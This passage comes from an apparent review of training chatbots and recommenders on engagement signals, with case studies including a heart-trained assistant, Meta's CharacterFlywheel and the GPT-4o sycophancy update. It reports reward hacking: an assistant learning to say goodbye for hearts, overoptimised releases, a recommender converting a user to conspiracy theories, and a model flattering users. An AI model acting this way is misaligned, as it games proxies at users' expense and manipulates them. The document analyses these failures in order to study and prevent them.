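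They also checked how much accuracy they lost by training on single replies instead of pairs. On a public set of comparisons, they kept one reply from each pair and trained a yes-or-no classifier. It picked the better reply only about 3% less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

Han and colleagues next tested whether the model could forecast hearts. They used it to score ten candidate chatbots' replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the changes in heart rate in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten chatbots, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. They suggest using the score to block releases that would lower the heart rate. However, none of the ten chatbots had been trained on the heart score, so the result doesn't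 show how well the score predicts hearts for a chatbot that has learned to raise it.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, learned from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on the safety reward. They differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In each round, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt and was trained on the best one, with a KL penalty. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users after training.

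| Weight on hearts | Average heart score | Live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Only the 28% rise is statistically robust. Han and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if every prompt were an independent trial, although some users leave many hearts and most leave none. If the variance in hearts were just 20% higher than a binomial model predicts, the 9.7% rise would no longer be statistically significant, whereas the 28% rise would remain significant at more than eight times the binomial variance.

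Han and colleagues report falls in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero. The differences between scores are more informative. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.25-point gap between the baseline and the version trained most heavily on hearts means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%.

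### Why the assistant learned to say goodbye

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The rate of heart emojis rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The heart-trained versions also tended to end conversations. One answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye, and again after each further message. Both heart-trained versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

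The habit came from the training data, where hearts often accompanied goodbyes. In most of those conversations, the user had probably got what they came for, which led to both the goodbye and the heart. A model that only predicts hearts can safely use the goodbye as a clue. But a chatbot trained on the prediction can always write "bye", even though it can't directly control whether the user is satisfied. Gao and colleagues discuss this kind of error as "causal Goodhart".

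Little in the training discouraged the habit, because each reward had its own set of prompts and the helpfulness model never scored the replies that the heart model was rewarding. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then earn the reward when the user was leaving, but not in answer to "hello".

This is proxy divergence rather than overoptimisation, because the live heart rate did rise. The average predicted heart score rose by 18% and 33%, and the live rate by 9.7% and 28%. Both live increases were smaller, but the predictions lie within their margins of error. Meanwhile, the assistant was closing conversations that users had not finished, and its helpfulness score fell.

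The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% rise. Replies with "bye" increased by about 2 percentage points. If those extra replies were twice as likely as average to get a heart, as in the training data, they would raise the overall rate by about 2%. The warmer tone is a more likely cause of most of the rest.

Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because the metric is hearts per reply. If users leave one heart in every 100 conversations, and each conversation has ten replies, the heart rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot starts ending conversations after eight replies, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, with no extra hearts. Han and colleagues don't report hearts per user or the number of replies per conversation, so the size of this effect is unknown.

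### CharacterFlywheel

Nie and colleagues released fifteen versions of their chatbot between March 2024 and March 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. In each cycle, annotators ranked alternative replies in recent conversations. The team then retrained the reward models on all the rankings so far and trained the chatbot against those models.

The team judged each new version by two metrics over a seven-day A/B test. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all:

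$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{active days}_i}{7} \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\text{total activity}}{\text{number of active users}}$$

Depth can mislead because the group of active users changes. Suppose 100 people send 50 messages each in a week, and a better chatbot attracts another 20 who send 5 each. Average depth falls from 50 to 42.5, although nobody is writing less. Neither metric measures whether people benefited from the time they spent, and the two Meta studies did not measure users' welfare in any other way.

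A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the annotators' rankings supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The smaller models, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, only helped choose examples for the chatbot to imitate before reinforcement learning began.

The table shows the eight versions after launch. Breadth and depth are changes from the version then in use. Each win rate is the share of prompts on which the annotator-trained reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. The team calculated these rates separately for prompts from users and from internal testers.

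| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

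The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. Most of the gains in depth are well outside their margins of error, so this process did make people use the characters more, but some of the increase came from images rather than better replies. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate comparison, as much as the whole gain for that version. In version 10, the characters began to send pictures unprompted, and Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of that version's gain. A seven-day test also can't show whether people were still using the product a month later. Chai's reward models ranked differently on that measure than on conversation length.

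### Version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on users' prompts, 70.7%, but the worst result with users. Breadth did not change, and depth fell by 2.9% (± 2.7 points). This is overoptimisation, because predicted engagement rose and actual engagement did not.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model had learned little about. The win rate on internal prompts supports this. The reward model strongly favoured version 12 over its predecessor on users' prompts, but on the internal testers' prompts version 12's win rate fell to 43.7%. The improvement was therefore probably specific to users' prompts.

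The reward model was trained on annotators' judgements, not users' reactions. It may have wrongly predicted what annotators would find engaging, or annotators may have misjudged what keeps users talking. Asking annotators to compare versions 11 and 12 would have helped to separate these explanations, but Nie and colleagues report such comparisons only for versions before launch.

In response, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. The evidence for the 65% limit is weak. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to it, but they also report win rates of 66.5% for version 11 and 68.1% for version 14. A strict limit would have blocked both versions, which had the second-largest and largest gains in breadth.

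The gap between win rates fits the results better. It was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14, and no more than 6 points for any other version. But one failure in eight releases isn't enough to set a threshold for either rule.

### The law of overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues found that the rise and fall of the gold score in their 2022 experiments followed a regular curve. With d as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, the score followed one of two formulas:

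$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-N score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the score peaks at d = 2, or choosing the best of about 150 replies. The gain would disappear only at d = 4, or choosing the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to data for up to 1,000 replies, then found that it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

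Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could be optimised further before quality fell. Larger policies did not overoptimise more than smaller ones. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Random error in a reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Replies that score 2 points above the mean then average 1 point above it in true quality. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better reply on average. For quality to fall, the reward model has to make systematic errors about the replies that training favours. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

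Later work shows that the curve doesn't depend on a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well. When the penalty for drifting was weak, the models were often at their best after training on only a quarter of the data. Correcting for length did not remove the problem.

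Researchers disagree about whether the fall is inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it a "structural guarantee". But in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-N, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which it never falls, where a reward model overstates the quality of every reply by the same amount. The model is badly calibrated but still always picks the best reply.

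### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat each reply's true quality as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

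K is the KL divergence allowed in training, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given reply is relevant to a new prompt. The second term comes from the number of relevant replies in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about any other reply, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. On average, the best of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

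With a million comparisons and p = 1%, the second term is about 9.9. Letting the policy drift further than K = 9.9 can't raise this limit and gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise the figure only to 12.2, so the amount of optimisation the data allow grows very slowly.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 replies. A curve in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the peaks grow slowly with M. The theory assumes that the labels reflect true quality, apart from random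 noise, so it does not cover a goodbye habit that the reward model would learn more reliably from more hearts.

Companies usually respond to overoptimisation by collecting fresh labels on the new chatbot's replies and training again. Gao's formula suggests why this helps. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

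which is βd log k more than a single round would achieve. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a gold reward model. The gap between predicted and gold scores shrank each time, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The two choices that mattered most were training each reward model on the labels from every round, which worked better than using only the latest ones, and restarting each round from the original chatbot. Restarting was safer than continuing from the last version because a chatbot that had overoptimised badly seldom recovered. Nie and colleagues also pooled their annotators' rankings, and they describe training as starting from the original Llama 3.1 model. Restarting may be one reason version 13 did so well straight after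 version 12.

The reported figures show how quickly a reward model goes out of date. The November 2024 model predicted 62% of annotators' choices in the next batch of ready-made conversations, and 74% after retraining with that batch. Fresh prompts also helped in an A/B test, where a chatbot trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more depth than one trained on older prompts.

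### Keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning

Version 12 failed on a reward learned from annotators, whose rankings the team could check and filter. Nie and colleagues considered the models of users' reactions to be less reliable still, and list four biases that make them unsuitable as a direct reward:

- Users seldom give a thumbs up to a clarifying question, but they do give one to the answer that follows. A chatbot trained on thumbs would learn to write a long answer instead of asking.
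- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy of GPT-4o.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a very different share of positive reactions from others, such as making images. A reward model can score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- A user who was already happy is likelier to react well to the next reply, so the reward model relies too much on the earlier conversation.

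The first two biases favour some replies over others, and the second is the same pattern from which Han and colleagues' assistant learned to say goodbye. The last two depend mostly on the prompt, so they cancel when a system compares replies to the same prompt, unless the chatbot can change the subject to one that users reward more.

Prompt effects can still distort which prompts the chatbot trains on. When Nie and colleagues selected difficult prompts by their low average scores, they got four times too many romantic and role-play conversations, because long conversations score lower. They switched to prompts where the chatbot's replies varied widely in score.

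Limiting user signals to selecting examples does not reliably prevent a model from learning unwanted behaviour. Han and colleagues also selected the best of several replies and trained on it, and their assistant still learned to say goodbye. The important difference is probably that Nie and colleagues made user signals secondary to a reward model whose training data they controlled. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes at a heart weight of 0.1, which suggests that the strength of the signal also matters.

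Correcting the reward model doesn't always stop unwanted behaviour. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and now clean up the training prompts too.

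A company with enough traffic can also skip the reward model and train on users' actual reactions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches in a live video recommender. Training on a reward model raised watch time by 0.54%, and training on real reactions by 0.61%. The report gives no margins of error, so the difference may be due to chance. It argues that real reactions reduce the risk of reward hacking because they directly reflect what users prefer. Using them does avoid a learned predictor's errors, and therefore the kind of failure seen in version 12. But an assistant trained on actual hearts could still learn to say goodbye, because users do leave hearts when they end a conversation.

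## When does more engagement mean a better outcome for the user?

Training on users' reactions benefits them only if those reactions reflect what is good for them. Standard welfare economics, as Dalton and Ghosal describe it, makes the revealed-preference assumption, which treats the preferences people reveal in their choices as identical to their best interests. Under this assumption, if a woman keeps watching cooking videos when she could close the app, the next video must be worth more to her than anything else she could do with the time. A recommender that gets her to watch more would therefore make her better off. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that RLHF rests on the same theory, and that most AI researchers adopted it without considering alternatives.

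### The case for revealed preference

One argument for the assumption is that people's choices show what they want more reliably than their statements do. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford gives the example of people who say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the burger. If their orders show what they want, a survey only adds noise. Stafford thinks this argument is only partly true.

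The other argument is about who gets to decide. Thoma (2020) explains that economists who infer preferences from choices show humility about other people's interests, because they don't substitute their own view. Woodford raises a similar worry about government "nudges", which require somebody to decide which way to steer people and on what grounds. A designer who replaces watch time with a score for "worthwhile" viewing faces the same question.

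The main difficulty, as Thoma also explains, is that people choose differently in different contexts, often in ways that no single set of preferences can explain. An economist then has to decide which choice reveals what the person wants.

### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants a refill, when the guest is hoping the host will take the bowl away. Like a well-meaning host, the platform in the paper's model aims only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

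The user sees a stream of items and has two decision-makers inside. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, one of two things happens:

- With probability p, the item hooks system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
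- Otherwise system 2 decides. It stays if it still wants more and leaves if it has had enough.

After each item, System 2 stays interested with probability q. Items are worth v to it on average while it is interested, and nothing once it loses interest. With each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and q its "span".

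A session therefore has two parts. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user then keeps going until an item fails to hook system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The expected session length T and the expected utility S are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If S would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't open the app at all.

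The platform can observe T but not S. Raising either q or p makes sessions longer, but a higher q increases utility (as long as v is above W) and a higher p reduces it. The table shows an example with v = 4 and W = 1.

| Content mix | q | p | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 |

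Both new mixes lengthen the session from two items to five, so they would score equally well in an A/B test that counts items, even though one more than doubles the user's utility and the other halves it.

If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, it sees engagement climb steadily until the session reaches eight items at p = 6/7, where the user's utility is zero. Beyond that point, the user suddenly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the most engaging mix gives the user zero utility.

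Content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that in the original mix v rises with p, so that v = 4 + 2p. Utility then increases from 6 to 7 as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and the session grows from two items to three. Beyond three items, more engagement means lower utility, which reaches zero when the session is 11.6 items long.

The model probably understates the harm platforms can do, because it assumes that System 2 correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. Under that assumption, no user is worse off on average than if they had stayed away. People who underestimate how long they will scroll can end up worse off. The model also leaves out habit, because it assumes that a user's tastes don't change with use.

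*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) makes a similar split for choices among several items. Each item has some enrichment, which is what the user really wants, and some temptation. The user picks according to a weighted mix of the two. The paper leaves open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else.

### When engagement and utility move together

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging mix of content differs from the best mix for the user, the engaging mix is more moreish, or it holds interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both.

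Lower value per item can harm users even when they aren't impulsive. A platform might stretch one short instructional video into a long series, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 but cutting v from 4 to 2. With p still at zero, the session grows from two items to five and utility falls from 6 to 5. The same thing happens with the step-by-step cooking assistant, where the cook has a good reason to send each message.

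Engagement is a reliable guide when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. If p is never above a, and v is always within b of some typical value v₀, then choosing the most engaging mix costs the user at most

$$2bT^{*} + \frac{a(v_0+b)}{1-a}$$

where T* is the session length under the best mix. For example, let a and b both be 0.1 and v₀ be 4. If the best mix gives a utility of 15 over five items, a platform that maximises engagement loses the user at most 1.5. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

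A platform can't observe p, q or v directly, but the model suggests some signs to look for:

- Surveys can show whether people are more or less satisfied after long sessions. If satisfaction keeps falling as sessions get longer, the content is probably very moreish.
- Users can say how long they meant to stay. In the moreish mix above, the user wanted two items and watched five.
- Sessions may get longer while fewer people open the app.
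- Users may leave as soon as a suggested break interrupts them, which suggests that they had already had enough. More people choosing to switch on break reminders is another warning.
- Autoplay may increase viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, which would suggest that gossip is more moreish.

Interpreting these signs requires assumptions about how each design change affects users, and those assumptions can be wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a sleep-reminder campaign on a short-video platform increased late-night use because it led the recommender to match videos to users better.

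### When users choose well and still lose out

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, reach a similar conclusion while assuming that users have no inner conflict and always pick the best option they are shown. Engagement is still misleading because it counts choices without measuring how much each one is worth, and because users can't choose items the platform never shows them.

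On each visit, the platform shows two items and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same moderate value to everyone, apart from random variation. A small fraction f of users are fans of niche items and value them at (1 − f)/f, while the rest value them at −1, so the average value of a niche item is zero. If 1% of users are fans, each fan values a niche item at 99, compared with, say, 1 for a popular item.

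With these values, users who see two popular items pick one of them 84.5% of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, the rate among non-fans falls to 75.5%. Fans almost always pick the niche item, but their rate can rise only from 84.5% to 100%, however much they love it. Trying niche items on everyone lowers engagement by about 9 points per visit, while catering to the fans afterwards raises it by at most 0.16 points, averaged over all users. The platform would need about sixty visits to recover the engagement lost in the trial, and more if fans were rarer. Besbes and colleagues prove that however much a platform values future engagement, it maximises engagement by never showing niche items if fans are rare enough.

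They compare this with a policy that first shows one item of each kind, then stops showing niche items to users who skip them. When fans are extremely rare, the results relative to showing only popular items are as follows.

| Weight of each visit relative to the one before | Engagement | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
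| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Exploring does users little harm because the slate has two places, so a user who dislikes the niche item can still take the popular one beside it. About 91% of non-fans show that they are non-fans on the first visit by not picking the niche item. The system can therefore recover most of the lost utility from ordinary choices, without a survey.

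The size of the gain depends heavily on how the model assigns value. Nearly all of the gain goes to a few extremely enthusiastic fans, while everyone else has a slightly worse start. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations where the platform didn't know these values in advance. They found the same pattern when few users liked the niche items, though not for every distribution of tastes.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a slate can be too long because each added option is another chance to tempt system 1. If each option independently has a 20% chance of doing so, at least one of five will 67% of the time. But longer slates also give system 2 better options. Maximising engagement tends to produce more options than are best for the user, though it can also produce too few.

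### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses objectives that omit something people care about. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. A designer gives the system a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the system maximises it.

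"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designer rewards only advertising revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being.

Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the feed reaches 5, 5, 5 and 5, a total of 20, which is the best possible outcome. But the proxy can still go higher, so the system continues to 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of about 14, which is lower than at the start. Because the early gains were real, an evaluation at the halfway point would not have revealed the later decline.

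In this example the loss stops because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can fall below any level, whichever attributes the designer omits, under these conditions:

- Any big enough change to the world is either impossible or bad for people. This is typically true when each attribute matters less, or costs more to increase, the more of it there is.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
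- The system pursues the same objective to its limit.

They call the result overoptimisation, but it is a case of proxy divergence.

Engagement doesn't fit the theorem exactly, because the proof requires a proxy that doesn't depend on the omitted attributes at all. Engagement can depend on them, since it falls when users leave an app that gives them too little. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, being able to leave keeps the user's utility from going below zero. The theorem is probably a better guide to harms that don't make people leave, such as damage to a community or harm that users don't connect with the app.

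Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that it can help if the system holds the omitted attributes constant, where it is able to, or if the designer keeps updating the objective to include whatever people currently care about most. Updating works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises.

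### When the system changes the user

So far the user's preferences have stayed fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider systems that can change them. In their main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob dislikes the idea and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings over three recommendations add up to +100, so a recommender that sums Bob's ratings as he gives them gets its highest total by converting him.

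Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for users who can change once and not change back. If the changed user would give a higher average reward than the original user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the user. Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create another. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait loses the user's trust later.

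They then compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Turning users into people who are easier to please pays off |
| The user at the end | Objections from the earlier user count for nothing |
| The user at the start | Early preferences become locked in, even unhealthy ones |
| The user as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course |
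| The user at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The user now, ignoring the future | The system chooses clickbait |
| One privileged version of the user | Somebody has to pick that version |
| Every version the user could become, with none worse off than without the system | Doing nothing is often the only option that qualifies |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement usually follow the top row. Judging outcomes by the user's initial preferences can also cause harm. A therapy chatbot trained this way could encourage a patient's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them when training began. Retraining on fresh preferences doesn't necessarily help either, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

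These toy examples, with rewards chosen to make the point, prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems change people in this way. The problem they illustrate is harder than the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because the system may have shaped the reflective self that judges the outcome.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes checking whether people still endorse the whole course of an interaction when they look back on it, and acknowledges that the answer depends on when they are asked. Used alone, this check would also have the weakness in the table's second row, since a system could win people's endorsement by changing them.

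### Which judgement should count?

Kleinberg and colleagues side with the reflective self, which is controversial. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. It argues that these economists picture a person as a rational agent "trapped in an outer psychological shell", and that this picture is psychologically and philosophically problematic.

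Reflective judgement can also be wrong. Stafford contrasts the music people claim to like, sometimes pretentiously, with the music they play. A man who regrets an evening of comedy videos may be judging it by someone else's standards, and may have forgotten how much he needed the rest. Both his regret and the fact that he kept watching are evidence about his welfare.

There is also no agreed measure of welfare that could settle the matter. Bernheim finds serious conceptual difficulties both in inferring well-being from choices and in measuring it directly. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* describes the field's methods as a "hodgepodge" that includes labelling some choices as mistakes, respecting all choices, and asking people how happy they are. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) suggests a working presumption in favour of people's informed and unbiased judgements. That is a sensible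 default, but it doesn't establish whether the man with the companion chatbot is less biased when he is using it at one in the morning or when he looks back at breakfast.

These objections make it hard to say that a particular hour online was wasted, but they don't make engagement a good measure of welfare. Padding a video wastes a viewer's time whatever one believes about inner selves, and the users in Besbes and colleagues' work are worse off even by the standard of their own choices.

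Simulation avoids the measurement problem because the researchers decide what each user values. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated 250 people choosing where to go after work. An outing's utility was its enjoyment minus the cost of the trip. The standard recommender ranked places by signals such as popularity, proximity and past feedback. Two other versions used the same ranking but filtered the suggestions. One suggested only outings with at least a 60% chance of being worth the trip. The other suggested only outings with low expected regret, meaning the shortfall from the best outing available.

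| Recommender | Average utility | Outings not worth the trip | People worse off than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probably worth the trip | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Low expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Knows everyone's preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender made almost as many people worse off (39.7%) as better off (43.8%). The regret filter cut the share who were worse off by about a fifth, although in their conclusion Uğurel and Yabe put the reduction at roughly 30%. Stricter filters didn't keep helping, and when the recommender had to be 90% sure that an outing was worth the trip, it suggested nothing.

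The filters used the same utility formula that governed the simulated people, an advantage a real product wouldn't have. A company would have to infer the formula for real users, mainly from their clicks, ratings and visits.

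## What do assistants learn when users' approval is the reward?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later described the test results that persuaded the company to release the update.

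### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. Engineers test many small changes to this training separately, then combine them into one model. The April update included fresher data and changes to how the model used feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

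The combined model did well in most offline tests, which score replies to a fixed set of prompts. It also did well in A/B tests with a small number of users, where OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It launched the model because of the test results, and later called that decision wrong.

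The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the update, known internally as HH, stood out among a handful of candidates. Four employees told them that users in the A/B tests preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

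The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

This looks like proxy divergence, which A/B tests that count approval are poorly suited to detect. It is less clear why test users liked a model that drew loud complaints within days of its release. The people who complained may have been a small minority, or flattery may become more annoying once people compare their conversations and find that the model flatters everyone.

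### How much was due to the thumbs?

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". In the longer account, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

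Changes that look harmless on their own can add up. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the total 0.08 points towards flattery. Any one change cuts the honest reply's lead to 0.12, and any two cut it to 0.04. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04 and training starts to favour it, even though testing each change separately would have shown no problem.

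OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published neither the weight on the thumbs reward nor the results of training the same model without it, so outsiders can't tell whether that reward alone would have caused the problem.

Press reports put more of the blame on user feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that relying on user signals significantly increased the number of daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

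Besides thumbs ratings, Schechner and colleagues describe LUPO ("local user preference optimization"), which used the head-to-head choices that ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users liked the results, so engineers kept using the signals despite warnings from some staff that overuse could make the model unsafe.

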